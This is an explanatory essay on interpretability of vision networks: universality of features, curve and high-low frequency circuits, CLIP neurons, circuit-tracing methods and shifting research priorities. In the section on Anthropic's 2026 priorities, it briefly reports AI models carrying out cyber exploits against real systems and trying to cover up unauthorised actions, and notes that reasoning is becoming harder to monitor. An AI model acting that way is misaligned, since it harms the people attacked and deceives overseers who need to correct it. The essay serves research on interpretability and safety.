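Discussions of universality often conflate three claims: that networks have similar activations, that they learn the same features, and that they contain the same circuits. Two networks can have similar activations without having matching neurons, and they can share a feature but compute it with different circuits.

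Suppose one network has a neuron for curves, with activation c, and a neuron for colour contrast, with activation k. A second network has two neurons with activations 0.6c + 0.8k and 0.8c − 0.6k. These combinations preserve distances, so any two images are equally far apart in both networks. A similarity measure based on distances therefore gives a perfect score, although neither neuron in the second network is a curve detector. The second network still has a direction for curves, but the score doesn't identify it.

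Networks with the same feature can also have different circuits. Let x be the change in brightness across an edge, positive if the right side is brighter. To detect either kind of edge, InceptionV1 adds two opposite detectors:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A network with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, could instead compute

2 ReLU(x) − x

Both circuits give 3 for x = −3, and they agree for every other x too, so someone who recorded only the outputs could not tell them apart.

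Olah and colleagues proposed a demanding test in *Zoom In*. Researchers should first characterise several features carefully, then show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. Finally, they should find matching features in several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but a sceptic could reply that those neurons may detect different things. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs.

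### The comparison that never appeared

By this standard the group had only anecdotal evidence in 2020. *Zoom In* showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet (an influential 2012 design), InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The group had also seen such detectors in InceptionV3 and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. All these networks were convolutional, and both kinds of detector belong to early layers, so the examples couldn't show whether later layers or other kinds of network also share features.

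The group planned a systematic comparison of curve detectors across networks as its third article on curves, but Distill never published it. The test that *Zoom In* had proposed was therefore never carried out on curve detectors, the best-understood family of neurons in InceptionV1. The published evidence on curves from those years consists of a row of pictures and the group's report that it found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model it examined carefully.

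### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in mixed3a, about 6% of the layer, that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth. One fires for a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background.

To find out how the network builds these neurons, the researchers examined the weights from the layer before. They used matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. It divided the earlier neurons into two groups, one for fine textures (H) and one for smooth areas (L). Each detector combines the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement. A simplified version for fine detail on the left is

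r = (H − L on the left) − (H − L on the right)

If the left side is all fine detail and the right side is smooth, r = 1 − (−1) = 2. The mirror image gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A patch with the same texture on both sides also gives 0.

The article reports similar detectors in three other networks, at nearly the same relative depth:

| Network | Layer | Depth in the network | Fine and smooth groups in the weights |
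|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | not reported (InceptionV3 has them) |

This is the best evidence from the thread that different networks learn the same circuit. In every network the researchers tried, one group from the factorisation responded to fine texture and the other to smooth areas. The number of groups is not itself evidence, because the researchers set it to two.

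The match covers only the connections from the preceding layer into the detectors. In InceptionV1, eight of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to the detectors help to detect boundaries, but the article doesn't report what the detectors feed into in the other networks. The evidence across datasets is also weaker, since a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places had only a few approximate examples of the detectors.

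### A possible counterpart in mice

Olah and colleagues wrote that discovering a feature unknown to biologists in artificial networks, and then finding it in animals, would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Curve detectors did not qualify because biologists already believed that animals had them. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a similar result in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to make 20 images for each neuron. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85% of the neuron's strongest predicted response.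 When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded at 75% of the level for the single best image, fairly close to the prediction.

The images showed that many neurons had a field of view in two parts. The neuron responded to any piece of a preferred texture in one part, but only to a specific pattern in the other. About 76% of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part. Another set of images used the outlines of birds, with each side of the outline filled with stripes of varying width and direction. For 39% of the neurons, only the width of the stripes changed across the boundary in the best image. For 22% only the direction changed, and for 38% both did.

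The researchers ran the stripe test on their network, not on the mice. Because that network is convolutional and was trained on photographs, some of the preference for such boundaries could come from the network itself. The two-part structure is better supported because they confirmed it in living animals.

The mouse neurons also resemble InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors only loosely. A high-low frequency detector responds to many kinds of smooth area on its smooth side, but the mouse neurons needed a specific pattern. These detectors are a small family in InceptionV1, whereas a preference for finer detail in one part of the receptive field was common among the mouse neurons.

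Ding, Tran and colleagues suggest in their discussion that the two systems may share a way of detecting boundaries, but they did not design the study to test the earlier prediction. One of them, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links to neuroscience with the Circuits group before 2020. The finding supports universality, but it is not the clean prediction that Olah and colleagues had hoped for.

### The curve circuit in a vision transformer

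Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers is a harder test of universality than comparing them with each other. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and use attention to exchange information between them, so there is no reason to expect them to learn a circuit just because it suits sliding filters.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the layers of DINOv2, a version of CLIP, and a transformer trained with labels (called ViT). People inspected and named about 6,600 of the features. In the label-trained transformer, early features were mostly colours, lines and other simple patterns, and later ones were parts and objects, much as in InceptionV1. The transformer's second layer also had curve features that each responded to one orientation and together covered all orientations.

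The researchers then traced one of this transformer's more complex curve features backwards. Colour contrasts in the first layer combined into a line feature, lines combined into a simple curve, and curves and lines together produced the complex curve. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in the same order.

This shows that the two networks work in a similar way, but not that they learned the same weights. The links in the transformer's circuit estimate how much one feature influences another, averaged over all patches. Averaging discards the spatial arrangement, which was the most convincing part of the InceptionV1 circuit because the positive weights themselves lie along a curve. The transformer circuit also covers only one feature in one of the three transformers. Methods for finding circuits don't always identify a unique one, since several structurally different circuits can pass the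 same tests in toy models.

The transformer also has features that reflect its own design. Some respond to particular rows or columns of the image. One detects L-shaped corners when they align well with the grid of patches but misses them when they are split across several patches. A convolutional network slides its filters across the image, so it has no such grid. Even in early vision, then, a catalogue of features would need some entries that apply only to certain architectures.

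### The late layers of CLIP

Curves and textures are useful for almost any visual task, so it isn't very surprising that they recur. Late layers are a harder case, and CLIP is the best-known example. Olah told 80,000 Hours that much of CLIP's early vision looked familiar, which was further evidence for universality. But near the end of the network, his group found neurons "very different from anything we'd seen before".

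*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes multimodal neurons, including one that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". The paper compares this neuron with a person detector in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

Architecture is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the versions of CLIP in this study process images with a ResNet, which is also a convolutional network. The training task is a better explanation. InceptionV1 could classify images without recognizing text in them, whereas CLIP had to match images with captions from the internet, which often mention celebrities, places and holidays.

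CLIP's late neurons have a counterpart in people. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. CLIP and people both learn about celebrities from pictures and words together, so the resemblance fits the idea that a network's late features depend on what it has to learn.

But CLIP models also differed from one another. Goh and colleagues looked at four of them and found that chance partly determined which people and places got their own neuron. Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but not all had one for the United Kingdom. Some had several neurons for different parts of Africa, while others seemed to have only one for the whole continent. How often a place appears in the training data doesn't fully explain which places got neurons.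 The researchers guessed that a model can use a neuron for Europe to represent the United Kingdom, but has no equally natural group for Australia.

A missing neuron doesn't prove that a feature is missing, though. OpenAI noted in its 2021 summary of the work that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and concluded that the information was probably in a direction or a more complex manifold. A model without a neuron for the United Kingdom might likewise have a direction for it. Comparing networks neuron by neuron can therefore make them look more different than they are.

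### Dictionaries shared between models

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to compare directions instead. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for the final layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from captions) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each model i has its own encoder Eᵢ and its own set of directions Dᵢ, but all three use the same list of feature amounts z:

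z = Eᵢ(aᵢ)

âⱼ = Dⱼ z, for every model j

Here aᵢ is model i's activation for an image, and âⱼ is model j's reconstructed activation for the same image. At each training step, the researchers picked one model at random, encoded its activations and used the result to reconstruct the activations of all three models. Training minimised the total reconstruction error. If entry 40 of the list stands for animal haunches in one model, it must therefore help reconstruct the other two models' responses to the same images.

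The resulting dictionary included colours, textures, parts and whole objects. More widely shared entries also tended to be more important. The shared entries are encouraging for universality because the models were trained on different tasks and the comparison covers their final layers, where CLIP's neurons had looked unfamiliar. However, DINOv2 had some features that the other two models lacked.

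However, the method pushes the models towards a common dictionary, and it can match features that are only similar, a problem Olah and colleagues warned about. Suppose one model has a feature for fur, another has one for dogs, and 95% of the furry things in the training images are dogs. A single dictionary entry could represent both features with little error, because they would differ only on the occasional image of something else furry, such as a cat or a rug.

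Thasarathan and colleagues made a partial check by optimising a separate image for each model to activate the same entry. For some entries, the images recognisably showed the same thing, such as curves or the faces of a crowd. The researchers also found shared features that autoencoders trained on one model at a time had missed. Joint training may be better at finding real features, or it may create some by forcing the models to agree. Testing the entries on images chosen to separate likely lookalikes, such as cats and rugs for the fur example, would help to decide which explanation is right.

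### Whether large models converge

A broader debate concerns whole layers instead of individual features. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes it as the claim that larger models trained on more data converge towards one shared representation of the world, whether they learn from images, text or sound. To test this, researchers give images to a vision model and matching captions to a language model, then compare the activations. The results depend heavily on how they measure the similarity between the two sets of activations.

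One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), computes the similarity of every pair of items in each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. Another counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The table gives a toy example in which each model places six items on a line.

| | Corgi | Terrier | Car | Van | Ferry | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
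| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score is 100%. But model A puts cars between dogs and boats, while model B puts dogs between cars and boats, and the CKA is only 0.25.

Model size can also inflate CKA scores. If two models have unrelated random activations, with p neurons each, and are compared on n items, the standard score is about p/(p + n). With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.80 for 4,000. Larger models could therefore seem to converge even if they had learned nothing in common.

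*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, after a correction for such effects, CKA no longer rose with model size, but models still agreed about which items were near neighbours. It proposes an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which only these local relationships converge. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues found this version too narrow. In their tests, models also converged on how items are related across the whole dataset, but much less on the exact distances between them.

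Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that it levels off, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close the gap between vision and language. It also criticises the original tests for using small datasets with one caption per image, where two models can agree despite organising their representations differently. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

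Training may not be the main source of similarity between networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score can therefore come largely from a shared architecture, so comparisons of vision models also need an untrained baseline.

These studies reasonably support the claim that capable models converge on which things they represent as similar. They provide little evidence about whether the models share features, because two models can have completely different neurons and still get a perfect score, as in the rotation example. The studies also mostly compare pairs that include a language model.

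### Why there is no periodic table yet

The claim that networks share features is well supported for early vision, where edges, lines, curves and high-low frequency detectors recur across many networks. It is plausible for late layers, but there it depends more on the training task and on how researchers look for features. The claim that networks share circuits has the least support. High-low frequency detectors have matching weight patterns in several convolutional networks, and the transformer's curve circuit follows a familiar order, but neither result is enough to conclude that networks in general learn the same weights.

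Nobody has produced a periodic table of visual features. A table for early vision would have to list families, such as curve detectors, instead of individual detectors, such as "curve at 30°", because the number of curve features depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. A table for late layers would also have to state the training task, since a Spider-Man neuron helps a network match images to captions but doesn't help it tell dog breeds apart.

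The missing comparison of curve detectors would still be worth doing, and it could now include features that don't correspond to a single neuron. Researchers could train several convolutional networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and others that differ in design or data. The first group would show how much variation to expect by chance. Researchers could match curve features across networks by their responses to drawn curves, then compare the weights that connect features for small curves to features for larger ones. Finally, they could replace one network's curve activations with the matching activations from another, rescaled to fit. If the later layers still worked as well, the two sets of features would be interchangeable in practice.

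## Understanding a whole network from its weights

Knowing which features networks share would not explain how any one network uses them. In the June 2020 talk, Olah challenged researchers to "fully understand" a single non-trivial network and named InceptionV1 as the obvious target because the group had already studied it so much. Olah thought success would "profoundly change dialogue around neural networks", even if it took immense effort.

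Olah's plan had two difficult steps. Researchers would first work out what every neuron detects, then interpret the weights between neurons. The order matters because interpreting a weight requires knowing what the neurons at both ends detect. *Curve Detectors*, the 2020 study of the ten curve neurons, says that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, researchers would have a path to reverse-engineering a network completely. The group already knew that some neurons did not meet this condition, and Gorton calls polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original project.

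### Multiplying through the bottleneck

The bottleneck channels that feed the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters in an Inception module have no obvious meaning of their own, so the group multiplied through them to get weights between neurons it understood. The effective weight from input channel i to output channel o, at relative position p, is

W(o, i, p) = Σₖ B(o, k, p) A(k, i)

where A(k, i) is the weight from the input to bottleneck channel k, and B(o, k, p) is the weight from that bottleneck channel to the output.

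In the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, 256 input channels pass through 32 bottleneck channels to reach 96 output channels. The network stores 256 × 32 + 32 × 96 × 25 = 84,992 weights for this branch. Multiplying the two layers' weights together gives 256 × 96 × 25 = 614,400 effective weights, which are easier to read but contain no extra information. They also look more independent than they are, because changing a single input-to-bottleneck weight can alter 96 × 25 = 2,400 of them.

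A more serious problem is that the multiplication ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions. Suppose a bottleneck channel computes ReLU(curve − texture) and a later neuron multiplies the result by 2. The effective weights are +2 for the curve and −2 for the texture. If the curve has strength 3 and the texture 1, the contribution is 4, as the effective weights predict. With the strengths reversed, the prediction is −4 but the true contribution is 0. Texture can reduce this channel's contribution to zero but not below it. *Zoom In* acknowledges the omission but doesn't estimate how much it matters.

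### Reading the curve circuit

The curve circuit was the group's best example of weights that people can read. An early curve detector in mixed3a responds to a short arc, and a detector in mixed3b responds when early detectors are active all along a longer arc.

In a simplified version, the later neuron's grid has five cells along the arc. In each cell, an early detector of the same orientation has a weight of +1 and one of the opposite orientation has a weight of −1. The bias is −2.5.

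| Pattern in the image | Matching early detectors | Opposing early detectors | Weighted sum | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete arc | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Short fragment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S-shaped line | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the S-shaped line would give a sum of 3 and the neuron would respond weakly to it. The inhibition is therefore part of how the circuit works, and an account that listed only the positive connections would be wrong.

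In the real grids, an early detector tilted slightly away from the later one's orientation often has larger weights on the side of the arc where its tilt better matches the curve. The whole pattern also rotates from one curve detector to the next, an example of equivariance, so someone who understands one of the ten detectors needs little more work to understand the others.

Weights in deeper layers also encode geometry. In the dog-head circuit, the neurons that detect a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the correct side. Where the left-facing and right-facing pathways join, the positive weights extend in a different direction for each pathway, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

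A short description based on a neuron's largest weights leaves its many small weights unexplained. Each neuron in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b has 256 × 25 = 6,400 effective weights. Suppose five strong connections contribute 1 each, for a total of 5, and each of the other 6,395 contributes either 0.005 or -0.005. If the signs are random, the small contributions typically add up to about 0.4 in magnitude, and the short description is good. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 32 in magnitude, and the description misses most of what the neuron does. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but inspecting the large weights can't rule one out, so they also needed to test the complete explanation.

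### A circuit written by hand

The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit from its explanation. This is like what programmers call a clean-room reimplementation, in which they rebuild a program from a description of what it does, without copying the code. Olah reported in the 2020 talk that a small Python program had filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. The first neurons are Gabor filters. Later ones combine these into lines and early curves, and then into full curves.

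*Curve Circuits* gave the detailed account in January 2021. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues showed drawn curves to the artificial neurons and to InceptionV1's own, and both responded in approximately the same way across a range of sizes and orientations. The hand-written circuit was less robust to colour and texture. The learned neurons get some of their robustness from connections to texture neurons, which a description in terms of lines and curves leaves out.

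This is strong evidence that the explanation describes a working algorithm. It doesn't prove that the network uses only that algorithm, because two circuits can respond similarly to drawn curves and differently to photographs. Removing part of the learned circuit can show whether the network relies on that part. In the 2020 demonstration, the network misclassified animals facing right after the group removed a detector for right-facing heads. *Zoom In* promised a full article that would test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, but it isn't among the nine articles the thread published.

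The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, which Olah said in 2021 was the most that anyone had carefully understood. InceptionV1 has roughly 7 million, so the group's best-understood circuit covers about 0.7% of the network. This part was also relatively easy to understand because it has shallow layers, few polysemantic neurons and a lot of repetition.

### Tracing activations instead

People have to read the weights by hand, and there are 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of channels between mixed3a and mixed3b alone. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, describe this manual approach as impractical for large models. Transformers add a further difficulty because the strength of an attention head's connection between two patches changes with every image, so there is no fixed grid of connection strengths to read.

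Newer methods run the network on chosen images and measure which parts affect the answer. The direct method changes one part and runs the network again. A faster method multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the answer changes as that activation changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons.

The estimate that takes less compute can be badly off. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 3) outputs 1 when a and b are both 2. The gradient for each input is 1, so multiplying input by gradient gives each an importance of 2. But setting either input to zero lowers the output by only 1.

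Even the direct measurement is narrower in scope than reading the weights. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + 5c), and c detects something that appears in none of the chosen images. Tracing activations would give c no importance, though c has the larger weight and would dominate the neuron whenever it was active. The weights show that this could happen, but not whether c is ever active in practice. Activations are better for explaining how a network classified a particular photograph, but ruling out surprises on new photographs would require understanding the weights as well.

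Tracing is much easier to automate. In 2024, Rajaram and colleagues introduced a partly automatic method for vision models. According to Kwon and colleagues, it starts from a few example images and multiplies activations by gradients to find a single circuit for what the images have in common.

Kwon and colleagues wanted to find a separate circuit for each concept in an image. They started from neurons whose response to the image ranked in the top 1% across all images, then looked for connected neurons in the next layer. They counted two neurons as connected if switching off the earlier one substantially lowered the later one's activation and the two shared enough of the images that activated them most. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in a ResNet50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

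The first test ignores inhibition. If switching off a neuron lowers a later neuron's activation from 5 to 3, the raw score is 2, but if it raises the activation from 5 to 7, the score is 0. Applied to the curve circuit, this method would leave out the opposing curves that stop the detector from responding to an S-shape. Its circuits are useful for finding where a network represents a concept, but unlike the hand-written curve circuit, they are not complete algorithms.

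### How much a circuit accounts for

Automatic methods usually come with a score called faithfulness, which measures how much of the network's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left working. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* defines it as

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

where each term is the score for the correct class, relative to the average class. For the baseline, the researchers set every feature to its median value. If the whole model scores 12, the baseline 2 and the circuit 11.4, faithfulness is 9.4 / 10 = 94%.

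The residual replacement model is a simplified copy of a vision transformer that uses sparse autoencoder features in place of the activations passed between layers. To find a circuit, researchers pick the features in the last layer that matter most for the class, then the features in the previous layer that most affect those, and so on back to the first layer. Finding a circuit this way takes a few seconds per image.

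A circuit with high faithfulness gives the right answer, but it may not get there by the same steps as the full network. The researchers therefore also removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activation of its features in later layers fell. If the links are real, the later features should lose most of their activation. The table shows both measures for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

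| Model | Faithfulness, random features | Faithfulness, discovered circuit | Fall in later features, random | Fall in later features, discovered circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained with labels | 30.2% | 94.1% | 35.6% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 85.1% | 33.9% | 54.8% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 82.3% | 31.1% | 53.8% |

The circuits account for most of the class score but only a little over half of their own internal activation. The rest of that activation must come from features outside the circuit or from activity that the autoencoders failed to capture, which could be up to 15% of the variance in a layer. The method also skips the attention heads, and it averages over patches, which discards the spatial arrangement of the features.

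### Routes through a vision transformer

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for the connections between attention heads in vision models. Researchers had already used such edge-level circuits to study language models, but earlier work on vision had mostly identified important neurons or features without tracing how information moves between them.

The method needs pairs of images, such as a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph with the zebra replaced with plausible background. A program goes through the model's connections one at a time, replacing each connection's signal from the zebra photograph with its signal from the edited one. If the zebra score barely changes, the connection is not part of the zebra circuit and the replacement stays in place.

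In ViT-B, a standard transformer trained on ImageNet labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified their target class almost perfectly. They were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from the best gradient-based method. Related classes had similar circuits. For example, the Pembroke corgi circuit shared far more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit.

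These numbers are impressive, but the circuits they describe are coarse. The connections join attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and a ViT-B has only 12 MLP blocks, each with about 3,000 neurons. There are roughly 2,000 permitted connections, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 200. By comparison, the curve circuit alone has 50,000 parameters. We can learn from a coarse circuit that one block passes something important to another, but we still need to find out what each block computes.

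The accuracy figure is also limited because it covers only images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score. It is somewhat reassuring that when Żukowska and colleagues combined the circuits for two classes, the resulting model could tell those classes apart without further training.

Their best evidence comes from an intervention on a version of CLIP. A typographic attack places a misleading word on a picture, and CLIP often identifies the word instead of the object. The researchers found the circuits behind this effect for 13 words and suppressed the relevant activity in them. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text was on a border around the image, the defence was nearly as effective but reduced accuracy by about seven percentage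 points. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the circuits reflect real structure in the model.

However, the method doesn't find the same circuit every time. Circuits found from different samples of images of the same class had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share 75% to 89% of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that several routes in the model can produce the same result. If so, no single circuit fully explains a class, and a full account of the network would have to include the spare routes.

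Each of these methods explains one class or one image at a time, and none was an attempt at the 2020 challenge. Combining the circuits for a thousand classes would still not explain what happens inside the MLP blocks.

### A retrained InceptionV1

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the first people to work on the challenge, returned to it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper describes retraining InceptionV1 with the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes that researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. The original group had judged almost none of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata puts the share at 99% to 100% in the new version, and calls it the first non-trivial network "I feel I mostly understand". Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable.

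Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's later layers were overflowing because of architectural problems, and that the group mistook the result for superposition. If that is right, the main obstacles in 2020 were a badly designed network and weak tools. Cammarata also withdraws the best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, the car signal that spreads into dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

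The essay also gives a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape in both. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, had ruled out a subtle shared feature. Unlike the old explanation, the new one predicts that a plain drawn V will activate the neuron strongly and that a cat's furry leg with no V in it will not.

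In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Hilton was talking about the largest language models, so he could be right even if Cammarata is right about InceptionV1.

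The challenge depends on what "understand" means. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and "easily interpretable" is a judgement about neurons, whose interpretation is Olah's first step. A reader could recognise what every neuron in a network responds to and still be unable to say how the weights produce those responses, or what the network will do with an unusual photograph. The group met a harder test with the curve detectors by rebuilding them by hand. Success with a retrained network would answer Olah's question of whether anyone can fully understand a non-trivial network, but it would leave the original InceptionV1 unexplained, because the two are different networks.

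### The retreat from complete explanation

While Cammarata was becoming more optimistic, the largest interpretability teams were giving up complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

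Anthropic's team, which had inherited the Circuits programme, followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

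Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things. Newer models were also solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. A method that might explain everything in ten years would help little with either problem. The team had also found a complete explanation hard to achieve.

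The large teams dropped the 2020 challenge before anyone had established whether it was possible, first by changing models in 2021 and then by changing goals. Nobody has refuted it. Lindsey's reasons apply to enormous language models that companies replace every few months, and they would hold even if someone had explained every weight in InceptionV1. "Postponed" would be too generous, since none of the teams that left set a date or a condition for returning. Cammarata's essay is the closest thing to a new attempt, and it comes from a company that had kept working on neurons and features.

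### What AI agents could do with it

The amount of labour was one reason for dropping the challenge, but that reason is much weaker in 2026. The group spent months on the ten curve neurons. If they took three months, then at the same pace 10,000 neurons would take 250 years, or three months with a thousand AI agents working in parallel.

Cammarata already recommends running experiments "at agentic scale". In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to write descriptions of neurons in language models. They tested the descriptions in several ways, including simulating how a neuron would respond and creating inputs for it. They conclude that the neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. InceptionV1 ought to be easier to study this way, because it is tiny by comparison and the agents' work on its first five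 layers can be checked against years of published human research.

Deciding whether the agents have succeeded is harder. Olah asked in 2020 how anyone would formalise full understanding, and the question matters more when an agent can write 10,000 plausible descriptions. The hand-written curve circuit suggests a test in which agents write a short program for each neuron from its description, without copying the learned weights, and replace the neurons with these programs. If the network still classified photographs about as well, and made the same mistakes, the descriptions would capture most of what it does. Other agents could search for images to which a program and its neuron respond differently, which would expose rare second meanings that ordinary test photographs miss.

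This would be a severe test, because errors build up with depth, and descriptions that seem excellent for each layer alone could still fail for the whole network. InceptionV1 has twelve stages, counting each Inception module as one. If replacing any one stage preserved 95% of the network's accuracy and the losses multiplied, replacing all twelve would preserve only 54%.

Rebuilding a network in this way might still not satisfy Olah, whose complaint was that no human being understands one. At 100 words per neuron, the descriptions would total a million words without explaining any of the connections. A person could read that much but probably still couldn't predict what the network does. To make that possible, the agents would also have to find patterns that cover many neurons at once, such as the rotation that relates ten curve detectors.

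## Branches, weight banding and recurring circuit patterns

*Branch Specialization* lists three patterns that span many neurons: neurons of the same type gathering in one branch of a layer, horizontal bands in a network's last layer of weights, and symmetry between rotated copies of a feature. Distill published one article on each. The Circuits group compared these patterns to organs, and compared its earlier work on single circuits to the study of tiny veins.

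### Neurons that gather in one branch

An Inception module has four branches, and neurons in one branch can't use results from the others until the module stacks the outputs. The design doesn't assign kinds of features to particular branches. If training placed features at random, each kind would spread across the branches roughly in proportion to branch size.

In mixed3a, the branch with 5 × 5 filters has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, including all nine that distinguish black-and-white regions from coloured ones. In mixed3b, the same branch has 96 of 480 neurons, including all 30 related to curves, such as those for circles and spirals. The group put the odds of the second result arising by chance at less than one in 10²⁰. It apparently chose the categories after looking at the branches, so this figure overstates the evidence, but no plausible correction would bring the odds close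 to even.

The oldest example of branch specialisation is in AlexNet, whose designers split the first two layers in half to train them on two graphics processors. One half of the first layer learned black-and-white Gabor filters, and the other learned colour detectors. The same specialisation appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, divide the early layers of other networks, or train on photographs of places.

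Filter size may explain part of the pattern in InceptionV1, since a curve is larger than a patch of colour. But mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent and contain similar features, and the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors. Something besides filter size must also affect which branch a feature appears in.

The group guessed that the cause was a feedback loop during training. If a few of the large filters in a 5 × 5 branch happened to become sensitive to curves, training would favour channels in the branch's bottleneck that carry lines and small curves. Those channels would then make it easier for neighbouring filters to detect curves too.

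A feedback loop would explain why branches specialise, but not why separate networks divide their features in the same way. The group suspected that branches expose a division that ordinary layers already have. To check, it applied singular value decomposition to the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. The largest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate coarse detail from fine. A first layer with four branches should therefore split in both ways. The group trained a small network to test this, and its branches specialised in fine black-and-white detail, medium detail mostly in black and white, medium detail in colour, and coarse colour. One small network isn't much evidence, but the result could easily have contradicted the prediction.

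### How training divides the work

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied branches of identical design that differ only in their random starting weights. The network adds up their outputs. With a squared error, the gradient for a weight w in branch k is

∂L/∂w = (f(x) − y) · ∂vₖ(x)/∂w

where f(x) is the total output, y is the correct answer and vₖ(x) is the branch's own output. All the branches share the first factor. If the correct answer is 1 and one branch outputs 0.9 while another outputs 0.1, the error is zero, and this image no longer changes either branch. The second branch never has to learn what the first one does.

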